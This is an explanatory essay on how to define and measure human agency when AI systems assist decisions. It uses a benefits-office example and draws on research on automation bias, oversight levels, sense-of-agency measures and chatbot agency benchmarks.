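# Measuring human agency in AI-assisted decisions

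## What does human agency mean when an AI system takes part in a decision?

Human agency is people's ability to influence events, and their own lives, by acting intentionally. Psychologists, philosophers and sociologists studied it long before AI systems took part in decisions. It has since become a practical concern for public agencies, hospitals and companies, because AI systems now recommend, draft or carry out parts of decisions that staff used to make entirely themselves. A person usually still signs the final decision. Measuring human agency in AI-assisted decisions means finding out what that person can still do, for instance whether they could have decided the case differently or could explain the result to someone it affects.

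### A benefits officer with 1,000 claims

A benefits officer, for example, might have 1,000 claims to decide. An AI system has read each file and recommends granting or denying the claim. The officer opens the claim, looks at the recommendation and records a decision. The decision then takes effect, and payments start, stop or never begin. Some weeks later, a reviewer may look at the claim again because the claimant has appealed or the office checks a sample of closed cases. This sequence, from the claim's arrival to its review, is an AI-assisted decision workflow. The officer is its overseer, the person whose job is to check, approve, change or stop what the AI system does.

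The officer formally decides all 1,000 claims, but the system can influence those decisions before the officer opens the first file. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. In a benefits office, acquisition might mean choosing which six pages of a sixty-page medical file go into the summary. If the system leaves out a specialist's letter, the officer has no reason to look for it. Analysis might mean ranking the options, with "deny" first and a confidence score beside it. Selection might mean ticking "deny" by default, so that agreeing takes one click while granting the claim takes a typed justification. Implementation might mean sending the refusal letter at midnight unless the officer stops it. The recommendation is the part everybody can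 see, but it may matter less than the summary that came before it.

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public body that pays weekly compensation to injured people, uses a workflow with some of these features. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, described HICO, a tool built on a large language model that scans medical notes, letters, imaging and transcripts of check-in conversations for claims that may no longer qualify. According to ACC's internal documents, the goal was to identify claims that clinical advisors could suspend quickly. During the trial, staff had to treat each flagged claim as high priority and review it within 72 hours. If they referred a claim onward, ACC told them to ask why the incapacity was not related to the covered injury, and the clinical advisor received a pre-written question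 about whether the clinical information supported a link. So before the advisor formed a view, the tool had picked the claim and ACC had framed the question.

When staff picked the claims by hand, advisors recommended suspension in about 15 percent of them. With HICO the figure rose to 23.5 percent. The tool may find the right claims more often, but the flag and the wording may also push advisors towards suspension. To distinguish between these explanations, ACC would have to send some claims to advisors without the flag and with a neutral question. Human checking did have some effect during the trial. The first version of the tool flagged roughly 80 percent of claims for potential suspension, checkers judged those flags to be false positives, and ACC adjusted the selection criteria and the prompts. ACC maintains that HICO makes no recommendations, although in the trial the tool sorted claims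 into "suspend", "client on track" and "cannot assess".

### How researchers define agency

The best-known account of agency in psychology is Albert Bandura's. *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* (Bandura, 2007) lists four core features. Intentionality is forming intentions and plans for carrying them out. Forethought is setting goals and anticipating the likely results of one's actions. Self-regulation, which Bandura calls "self-reactiveness", is holding one's conduct to personal standards. Self-reflection is examining and correcting one's own functioning. A benefits officer can show all four. They intend to pay the people who qualify, and they consider how a wrongful refusal would affect a family. They hold themselves to a rule of never denying a claim without reading the doctor's letter, and after about 600 claims they notice that they have stopped following it.

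*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a test of how far chatbots support their users' agency, defines human agency more briefly, as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. It also takes a condition from the philosophical literature, that one of the person's norms or values must drive the action. A spasm in Parkinson's disease fails this condition, and clicking "approve" without judging the claim comes close to failing it too.

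This definition does not fit the officer well, because the future at stake is mostly the claimant's. On similar grounds, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that much of the research on oversight centres on the operator. Its central question is whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the judgement. The objection is fair, but the claimant's agency depends partly on the officer's. In *Agency*, Bandura describes proxy agency, in which people get what they want by influencing others who have the means to act on their behalf. A claimant who writes to the officer is trying to do this, and the letter can only work if the officer can still change the decision.

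A third definition comes from *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), a study in which 22 adults talked with a companion chatbot for a month. It divides agency into four dimensions. Intention is forming goals, plans or stances. Execution is carrying them out with observable effects. Adaptation is adjusting to feedback, constraints and context, as when the officer changes course because a payslip contradicts the summary. Delimitation is setting and recognising the limits of what anyone may intend or do. Each can lie with the human, the AI system, or both together. Of the four, an individual officer is least likely to hold delimitation. At ACC, for example, the trial's design excluded severe injuries and sensitive claims, and a case manager only had to work within that limit.

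Definitions of agency vary mostly because researchers needed them for different purposes. Bandura was arguing against psychological theories in which people merely react to inputs. Sturgeon and colleagues needed behaviours that a language model could score automatically, and Yun and colleagues needed to work out who was steering a chat. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, wanted an account that also covered animals and machines, so they describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each held to some degree, which gives both a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner a little agency. The capacities are representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this more or less independently.

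Some of the disagreement is also about values, and more data will not settle it. Sturgeon and colleagues count it in a chatbot's favour when it asks a clarifying question, but concede that an experienced user may prefer a direct answer. They also note that policy experts have defended "nudging" people towards particular choices, which others would see as a limit on agency.

### Six capacities

A more concrete list is useful to an office that wants to examine its own workflow. The table defines six capacities, which are things a person can do in the workflow, whether or not they do them in a given case. Each entry in the last column applies to an officer who has the other five capacities intact.

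| Capacity | What the officer is able to do | What goes wrong if only this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the claim, the grounds for the recommendation, and what the AI system contributed to the file | The officer can overturn a recommendation, but only by guesswork |
| Choosing | Weigh real options and settle the claim by their own judgement | The officer can turn down a denial, but has no room to say what should happen instead |
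| Refusing | Reject the recommendation, or work without the AI system, at a cost they can bear | The officer knows the denial is wrong and signs it, because departing from it takes a supervisor's approval and an hour they do not have |
| Revising | Reopen and change a decision that the AI system has shaped, when an error or new evidence turns up | A doctor's letter arrives a day late and the denial stands |
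| Remembering | Recall what they decided, why, and which parts came from the AI system; keep the skill to decide alone | Every claim goes well on the day, but six months later the officer cannot tell a reviewer which reasons were their own, or work when the system is down |
| Remaining accountable | Explain and justify the decision to the people it affects, under an obligation to do so | The officer decides well, and the claimant has nobody to ask why |

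This is a working division, and others are possible. One could treat refusing as part of choosing, split remembering into memory and skill, or start from Chai and Railton's seven and list learning separately. These six are useful in practice because each can fail without the others failing, and the failures need different fixes. For example, a better summary doesn't help an officer who needs a supervisor's signature to disagree. The six still affect one another, so an officer who never understood a claim will struggle to justify it later, however good their memory.

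### Authority, ability, use and feeling

Much confusion about AI-assisted decisions comes from failing to distinguish between the formal right to decide, the ability to decide, the use of that ability, and the feeling of being in control.

Economists separated the right from the reality some time ago. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model a subordinate proposes a project and a superior may overrule the proposal. The superior learns enough to judge with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The superior's expected payoff is

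E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the gain from the superior's own preferred project, α (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of that gain the superior can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, and g(E) is the cost of becoming informed. With probability E the superior really chooses. Otherwise the superior rubber-stamps whatever an informed subordinate proposes, and is right to do so, since an uninformed pick would probably be worse.

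In AI-assisted decisions, the officer is the superior and the AI system is the subordinate. If the officer has time to look properly into 200 of the 1,000 claims, E is 0.2, and the officer has formal authority over all 1,000 claims but real authority over only 200. On this view, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to overload rather than a flaw in the officer's character. How much harm it does depends on α, which is how closely the recommendations match what a well-informed officer would have wanted. The analogy is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has private interests and must be willing to make an effort. But if somebody else sets the AI system's objective, such as finding claims that advisors can suspend quickly, its recommendations can also differ from what a well-informed officer would have wanted.

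A person can also have an ability without using it. Suppose the officer agrees with all 1,000 recommendations. The record of decisions would be the same whether they read every file and found nothing wrong or read none of them.

The feeling of control is a separate matter. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) describes the sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. It distinguishes the feelings of having caused an outcome and of having controlled a movement from the feeling of having originated a decision, which researchers have rarely measured. Generative AI can affect this last feeling because it can shape a decision while it is still forming. An officer who reads a one-sided summary and then freely clicks "deny" may feel entirely in charge. Still, the feeling affects what people do. Bandura argues that people who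 do not believe their actions make a difference have little incentive to act or to persist when things get difficult, so an officer who feels powerless may stop using abilities they have.

When critics accused ACC of using HICO to cut costs, the corporation replied that humans still make all of its decisions, as Walton (2026) reported in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*. That reply concerns formal authority. Even if it is true, it doesn't show how much the staff who make the decisions can find out, or how often they do.

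### The human in the loop

Keeping a person in such a workflow is usually called "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define it as an approach in which people actively take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace the phrase to three traditions that give the person different roles: preventing harm in aviation, authorising grave actions in the debate over autonomous weapons, and giving responses that help to train the model in machine learning. A benefits officer can do all three at once if the office feeds their corrections back into the system. Laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on human oversight as a safeguard, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that a person's presence does not make the oversight reliable.

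*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that "human in the loop" and the looser "human on the loop", in which the person supervises and steps in when needed, both assume identifiable points of intervention. The officer with 1,000 separate decisions can intervene at each one, but AI agents (AI systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves) may not offer such points. They produce streams of minor actions, and reviewing every one would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

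Even there, automation bias is an obstacle. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. An officer shows it by approving a wrong denial or by failing to notice that the specialist's letter is missing. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish it from anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before making their own.

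*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think the human operator is unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Handling a breakdown takes more skill than normal running, but skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching may now be inexperienced. Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring a typed reason for every decision may fail in the same way. Operators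 get less practice as automation improves, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see what the operator should judge by. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

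The vigilance studies concerned people watching a source on which almost nothing happened, whereas the benefits officer has to act on every claim. Yet if the AI system is wrong on only 20 claims in 1,000, errors are rare here too, and the officer has to find them among 980 sound recommendations that look much the same. The "impossible task" applies less closely, because it is worst when the person has nothing to go on except what the machine has already processed better. An officer can check the recommendation against information outside the system, by ringing the claimant or reading the letter that the summary left out, provided the office leaves time for it.

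## How can a capacity be turned into something observable?

Logs may look identical whether or not an officer could have refused a recommendation. To tell the two cases apart, researchers must decide in advance what using the capacity to refuse would look like, then create a situation that calls for it. Social scientists call this operationalising a concept.

### From a capacity to a measurement

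The first step is to name a single capacity, because "agency" is too broad to measure. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (2023), a review of 161 papers on human-computer interaction, found that researchers often used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably and with a wide range of meanings. In *Balance Human Agency & AI Assistance*, Khoo, Ryan and colleagues consider widely recognised AI principles too high-level to put into operation, so they translate the risks behind those principles into specific research questions. For example, it is easier for an office to test whether an officer is able to refuse a denial they believe to be wrong than to settle whether its staff "retain meaningful control".

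Next, the officer needs an occasion to use the capacity. An officer who agrees with every recommendation in a given week hasn't shown whether they can refuse one. The office can wait for the AI system to make mistakes, or it can add a seeded error, which is a known mistake placed in the workflow to see whether the officer finds it. For example, the office could take a claim that a panel of experienced colleagues agrees should be granted and show it to the officer with a recommendation to deny. If the officer signs the denial letter, somebody must stop it from being sent.

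The office also has to state which behaviour will count before it sees the logs. Overturning the denial counts. Passing the claim to a colleague with a note might count, and so might phoning the claimant before denying the claim anyway. If the office decides afterwards, it will be tempted to count whatever its officers happened to do.

The measure also needs a specified denominator. Suppose the AI system is wrong on 20 of 1,000 claims and the officer corrects 15 of them. The officer has corrected 1.5 percent of all claims and 75 percent of the wrong recommendations. If only 16 of the 20 files contained any evidence of the mistake, the officer has also corrected 94 percent of the errors that could be found by reading the files. The 1.5 percent measures how often the officer departs from the AI system, the 75 percent how much protection claimants get, and the 94 percent how well the officer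 works with the files the office supplies.

The last step is to list what else could produce the same behaviour. An officer who distrusts the AI system and overturns everything will catch every seeded error. This is easy to check by counting how often the officer overturns correct recommendations. An officer may also recognise the test, perhaps because the seeded claims all arrive on a Monday. Ruling this out requires more care in planting the errors.

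### Three officers with the same override rate

An override is a final decision that departs from the AI system's recommendation. Offices like to count overrides because the log already contains them. The invented figures below show why a low override rate may not be good news, though it is easy to present that way. Each officer decides 1,000 claims and overrides 20 recommendations.

| | Officer with an accurate AI system | Cowed officer | Inattentive officer |
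|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations the officer recognises | 18 | 90 | 20 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations when no supervisor has to approve them | 18 | 90 | 20 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right recommendations that the officer overrides. The hit rate distinguishes the officer with the accurate system from the other two, but not those two from each other. The cowed officer notices most of the errors but accepts the wrong recommendations because each override needs a supervisor's approval, while the inattentive officer never notices the errors. To tell these two apart, the office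 can drop the approval rule for a random sample of claims, or ask officers to record a private opinion that has no consequences. The two officers need different remedies, since training in careful reading would not help the cowed officer, who already reads carefully.

Calculating a hit rate requires ground truth, meaning an independent standard for judging whether a decision was right. Successful appeals are a poor substitute because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and nobody appeals a wrongful grant. The calculation also requires a large enough sample of errors. If an officer catches 10 of 20 seeded errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 30 to 70 percent. A sample of that size can distinguish a vigilant officer from an inattentive one, but it is too small to rank colleagues.

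### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Any evidence that an overseer has been checking raises a similar problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) divided oversight into three levels in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of programmers supervising an AI agent. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, measured by their ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly did to look for evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as inspecting the code, rereading the requirements or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether the checking found and fixed a defect the researchers had planted, recorded as yes or no.

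Effective oversight is the only level that can't be measured without knowing the right answer. An officer can rate their own thoroughness, and software can count the pages they opened, without anybody knowing whether the claim deserved a grant. But the office can say that the officer found a problem only if it knows there was one. Effective oversight is therefore the hardest level to measure, which explains why organisations tend to report the other two. They are poor substitutes, since most of the programmers who missed a silent defect were confident that their solution was correct.

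The amount of activity in a log can overstate or understate a person's agency. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described long exchanges in which they typed little more than "yes", "no" or a request to fix something. A short prompt could mean that the user was inattentive or that they knew exactly what they wanted. Some oversight also happens before there is anything to review. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers steer AI agents through settings, prompts and jointly revised plans before the agents start work. A benefits officer might do the same by instructing the AI system never to recommend denial where a doctor's letter is missing, but a log that begins at the review screen would not record that instruction.

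Measures of effective oversight also have limits. If an office tests its officers only by planting cases with missing letters, it doesn't learn whether they notice wrong dates. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends measuring not only whether people detect errors but also how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether they recover the situation. Many organisations point to an approval button as evidence of oversight, but having one isn't evidence of any of these.

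### Measures of feeling

Psychologists have the longest experience of measuring agency, but they have mostly measured the feeling of it. The simplest instrument is a questionnaire. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) presents one developed with samples of 236 and 408 people, and reports two related factors, a positive sense of agency and a negative one. The scale covers a person's general beliefs about being an agent, independent of context, so it is the wrong tool for comparing a benefits office before and after it installs an AI system. Researchers adapt it for that purpose. For instance, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses six questions about a household robot, covering control, intention, predictability, free will, decision making and responsibility. A benefits office could ask its officers the same six questions about the screen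 that shows the AI system's recommendations.

Psychologists also wanted a measure that did not depend on what people say about themselves, and many settled on intentional binding. When someone deliberately does something and an effect follows, the two seem closer together in time than they were. Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, explain the usual procedure. The participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds, presses a button and hears a beep shortly afterwards. They report where the hand was at the press or at the beep. In baseline trials only the press or only the beep occurs. Compared with the baseline, people tend to place the press later and the beep earlier, and the binding score adds the two shifts:

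binding = (shift of the press towards the beep) + (shift of the beep towards the press)

If the press seems to come 15 milliseconds late and the beep 40 milliseconds early, the score is 55 milliseconds. A higher score supposedly reflects a stronger sense of agency.

The method seems impractical for an office because it needs a single click followed by a single effect, many repetitions and close attention. Bergström and colleagues' experiment used 30 repetitions per measurement and lasted about 80 minutes for three input devices. A more basic problem is that it is unclear what the score means. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, tested 78 people and reproduced the binding effect, but people with stronger binding did not report a stronger sense of having caused the tones. Later research reviewed in *Arousal, interindividual differences and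 temporal binding a psychophysiological study* suggests that the effect depends on causation rather than intention, because it appears wherever people link a cause to an effect. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, binding tracked the sense of agency when two humans moved together but not when a human was paired with a computer, which is the case relevant to AI-assisted decisions.

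The binding score also does not reliably predict how people experience a system or how well they perform with it. Bergström and colleagues found more binding when people tapped their own skin than when they pressed a button. But when people then played a simple game with the same devices, they felt no more in control with the skin input and performed better with the button.

People who work with AI systems often give an instruction and let the machine carry it out. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied this in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. In one experiment, participants pressed a key, a computer responded by speaking a command in a synthetic voice, and an outcome followed. In another, they played a game, so that the outcome meant something to them. People showed binding for the computer's immediate response but not for the final outcome. When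 asked afterwards, they still judged that they had caused the outcome, provided it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. By analogy, an officer who clicks "deny" may feel no connection with the letter that goes out at midnight and still accept, on reflection, that they caused it. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility should prompt them to reflect, because the immediate feeling of agency is not enough.

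The most awkward problem is that someone can steer a choice without weakening the feeling of having made it. Magicians, for example, "force" a card on a spectator who remains convinced of having picked it freely. Toida points out in *Forced Yet Free* (2026) that binding concerns the link between an action and its effect, so it cannot show who determined the choice behind the action. Toida also separates three reports that questionnaires often combine: "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided". The officer with the one-sided summary might sincerely agree with all three. A high questionnaire score therefore cannot rule out that the AI system determined the decision, although a low score is still a useful warning.

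### Who did the work, and how the AI system behaved

Other instruments use transcripts rather than feelings. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale to describe how much human involvement a task requires. At H1 the AI system acts alone, at H2 it needs minimal human input, at H3 the two are equal partners, at H4 the human leads with AI assistance, and at H5 the AI system needs continuous human involvement to function.

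Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied the scale to a random sample of 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. They rated 72 percent at H4 and 18.2 percent at H1 or H2. The results varied widely by task, with AI systems doing most of the work in 58.7 percent of conversations about creating presentations but only 4.9 percent of those about personal medical guidance.

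These figures describe how work was divided in a chat, not what the human was able to do. Someone who asks ten questions and then follows the advice exactly may look like the leader. The labels also call for some caution, because for privacy reasons an AI model assigned them and the researchers could not check them against the Claude conversations. They had tested the labelling instructions for each attribute on ten conversations from a public dataset. The model initially agreed with the human labels 56 percent of the time, and the researchers revised the instructions until agreement reached 100 percent. Because the instructions were revised to fit those examples, perfect agreement on them is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for the quarter of a million Claude conversations. The sample also left out Anthropic's products for AI agents, where people probably delegate more.

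One of the study's findings shows how the same behaviour can be read in two ways. People used the output unchanged in 21 percent of conversations on the lowest-stakes tasks and 13 percent on the highest-stakes ones. But on high-stakes tasks they also reworked the output less than on merely consequential ones (52 percent against 60), and more of them only asked for explanations (21 percent against 11). Shao and colleagues first interpret this pattern as closer scrutiny of high-stakes work, and later warn that it might weaken oversight of that work. The data fit both readings, and choosing between them would require knowing whether the people who asked for explanations caught more errors.

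HumanAgencyBench, a test of chatbots by Sturgeon and colleagues, scores the AI system's conduct without observing any human users. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 imaginary user queries and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, grouped them by similarity into 500 clusters and took the most central query from each. The chatbot answers each query once. A second model scores each answer by starting from ten points and subtracting for faults on a fixed list. For example, when a student asks for guidance but not the answer, a chatbot loses seven points for giving the full solution and four for asking no guiding questions. The final score is the average,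 converted to a percentage.

The 25 models scored low to moderate overall, with averages ranging from 24.2 percent for asking clarifying questions to 42.1 percent for avoiding value manipulation. When a user asked for a decision on an important matter, a typical chatbot expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. These results are out of date, since the newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are from 2025. Scores can also change abruptly between versions. On maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 percent, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7 percent.

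It is also hard to decide what a good answer is. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to assess 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the scoring model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while an individual's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a panel of ordinary people, who disagree with one another a good deal. The benchmark can help an office choose between products, but an officer may have no time to read a chatbot's questions, even if the chatbot has a perfect score.

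Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring harm to the user. They analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as whether a user handed value-laden decisions to the chatbot. Doctors have this potential over their patients too, simply because they control prescriptions. After a first screening, Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from "none" to "severe".

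Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might severely distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1 percent of those on software development. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had drafted. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and taken distorted actions in 0.018 percent. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may not come back to tell the chatbot. The grading was also only roughly accurate. More than 95 percent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so grades one level apart could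 still differ substantially.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. An office that judged its AI system by staff satisfaction could therefore be systematically misled. The study is less helpful on what people remain able to do, because it deliberately examines outcomes rather than capacities. A person who has a chatbot write a public comment that misstates their position counts as disempowered, even though they could have written an accurate one.

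### A test for each capacity

Since none of these instruments measures the six capacities directly, an office has to build its own tests. The table suggests one for each.

| Capacity | Observable behaviour | Test | Denominator | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The officer identifies the grounds for a recommendation and notices what the file lacks | Leave a decisive document out of some summaries, or change one fact and ask what should follow | Claims with a planted gap or a changed fact | Taking a fluent explanation for understanding, when the officer is repeating the AI system's text |
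| Choosing | The decision follows the evidence, whichever way the AI system leans | Randomly vary the option that the AI system favours on comparable claims | Comparable claims, half with each lean | Taking agreement for deference, when both may have judged well |
| Refusing | The officer overrides a recommendation they believe to be wrong | Collect a private opinion, then compare it with what the officer signs | Recommendations the officer privately thinks wrong | Taking a low override rate for agreement |
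| Revising | The officer reopens a decision and corrects it | Send decisive new evidence after the decision on a sample of claims | Closed claims that received such evidence | Taking few reopened claims for few errors |
| Remembering | The officer recalls the decision, the reasons and the AI system's part in it, and can decide alone | Ask about old claims without the file, and switch the AI system off for some new ones | Sampled old claims, with and without an AI contribution, and claims decided alone | Taking the ability to look something up for memory |
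| Remaining accountable | The officer gives the claimant the reasons that actually led to the decision, and answers follow-up questions | Have a claimant's representative question the officer, then compare the answers with the log | A random sample of all decisions, including uncontested ones | Taking a signature for an answerable person |

Refusing and choosing need different denominators. Refusing concerns recommendations that the officer already believes are wrong, so its denominator excludes seeded errors they didn't notice. Choosing can be at risk even when the officer never feels any disagreement, so its test changes the AI system's lean and checks whether the decisions change.

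The misreading in the last row is common because two roles often fall to the same person. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI systems, separates authority (who issues the decision) from accountability (who must justify it, explain it or bear its consequences). The name at the bottom of a refusal letter shows who has authority, but not whether that person can give the claimant a true account of the reasons, which still has to be tested.

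### Delegating as an exercise of agency

Most of these tests count it as a failure when an officer accepts a wrong recommendation without checking. But delegating a decision can be a deliberate choice, as it often is when people rely on accountants or colleagues. An officer who has studied the AI system's record on simple claims, and leaves those to it to spend an extra hour on each difficult one, may be exercising more agency than a colleague who skims all 1,000 files. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They do not regard deference as disempowering in itself, and they regard losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

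Yang and colleagues found some support for the objection in how people feel about delegating. They asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. The robot that users controlled remotely received the highest ratings for sense of agency, followed by one that acted by itself after users had taught it by demonstration. A robot operated by an outside professional was rated no higher than a fully autonomous one. The sample was small and the robots hypothetical, but people seem to mind a machine acting alone less than they mind a stranger deciding how it acts. Participants wanted more control when the stakes were higher, such as in making a snack for a child with allergies.

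The objection is sound, but an office can test whether a particular officer has really delegated by checking whether the delegation was informed, bounded and revocable.

An informed officer knows roughly what they are handing over to the AI system. The office can test this by asking the officer to estimate how often the system is wrong on simple claims, then comparing the estimate with a panel's findings. If the officer guesses one in 200 and the panel finds one in ten, the officer did not agree to the risk that claimants face.

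When a delegation is bounded, the officer can say which claims it covers, and the rest come back to the officer. The office can test this by planting claims just outside the limit, such as a complicated injury that the AI system has classified as simple, and checking whether anyone looks at them.

Revocability is the easiest to overlook, because the officer seems to have the last word on everything. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say on whether to use an AI system's output does not by itself establish control over the resulting action, and asks whether users can revise a direction they gave earlier. In *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by a member of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, the speaker proposed measuring how easily people can take control back and how far their skills decay in the meantime. At the benefits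 office, the officer could resume deciding all back-injury claims one morning while somebody records how long the change takes, whether a manager objects, and how well the officer decides them. Control cannot be taken back over an irreversible action, and if an AI agent asks only after taking one, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

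These checks also show who delegated the claims. If management decided that the AI system would handle simple claims, the officer did not exercise agency by going along with it, and management has to justify the arrangement. If the officer chose to delegate and the delegation passes all three checks, the delegated claims should be excluded from the denominator of the officer's hit rate. The office still has to count the errors in those claims, because a claimant who wrongly loses their income is harmed just as much when the delegation was well considered.

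## Does the person understand the decision and the AI's part in it?

Informed delegation and well-judged overrides both depend on how well the officer understands the claim, the AI system's general limits and the particular recommendation. An officer may understand some of these much better than others.

Suppose a warehouse worker files a claim for a back injury, and the AI system recommends denial because the file contains no medical evidence after March. An officer understands the case if they have read the file and know that the worker saw a specialist in May. They understand the system's general limits if they know that it often misses scanned letters, which they could know without ever having heard of this worker. They understand the output if they can say that the system recommended denial because of the gap after March, and that a letter from May would change the recommendation.

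### Testing each kind of understanding

To check whether a person understands the case, an office can borrow a test from research on pilots and drivers. Researchers there study situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Their best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the display and asks factual questions. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. The most extensive evidence of validity was for techniques that ask such questions, and for SAGAT in particular.

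A benefits office could blank the screen just before an officer records a decision, then ask the officer about the claim. The questions might be when a doctor last saw the claimant, whether the employer's account of the accident fits the medical notes, and when payments would stop if the claim were denied. At least one answer should appear only in the original documents, because otherwise an officer who has read only the AI system's summary could answer every question correctly. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) warns that the method is intrusive, so an office would use it on a few claims a month. The method also relies on memory. A pilot has to keep facts in mind because the situation keeps changing, but a claim file doesn't change and the officer can look things up, so it is fair to ask only about facts that decide the claim.

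To test whether the officer understands the AI system's general limits, researchers can ask the officer to predict what it will recommend on a new claim, a task called forward simulation. But if the system is right on 98 percent of claims, an officer who knows the benefit rules well and nothing about the system can score about 98 percent by always predicting the right answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, solved this by choosing test items so that the model was right on exactly half. Always predicting the right answer then scores 50 percent, and a score well above that shows some knowledge of where the system fails.

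The office can ask what evidence would show that a particular output is wrong. An answer like "a specialist's letter dated after March" counts if experienced colleagues agree that such a letter would change the decision, but "more medical information" is too vague.

Researchers more often use a related test called counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered input. This measures whether people know what would change the AI system's recommendation, which may differ from what would make it wrong. For example, if the system cannot read scanned letters, adding a letter that makes a denial clearly wrong leaves the recommendation at "deny". An officer who knows both what would change the recommendation and what would make it wrong knows where to look for errors.

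### Asking people whether they understand

Asking officers to rate their own understanding from 1 to 5 takes much less work, but people are bad at judging how well they understand something. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts classic experiments by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, in which people felt they knew how bicycles and zips worked but became much less confident once they had to explain them in detail.

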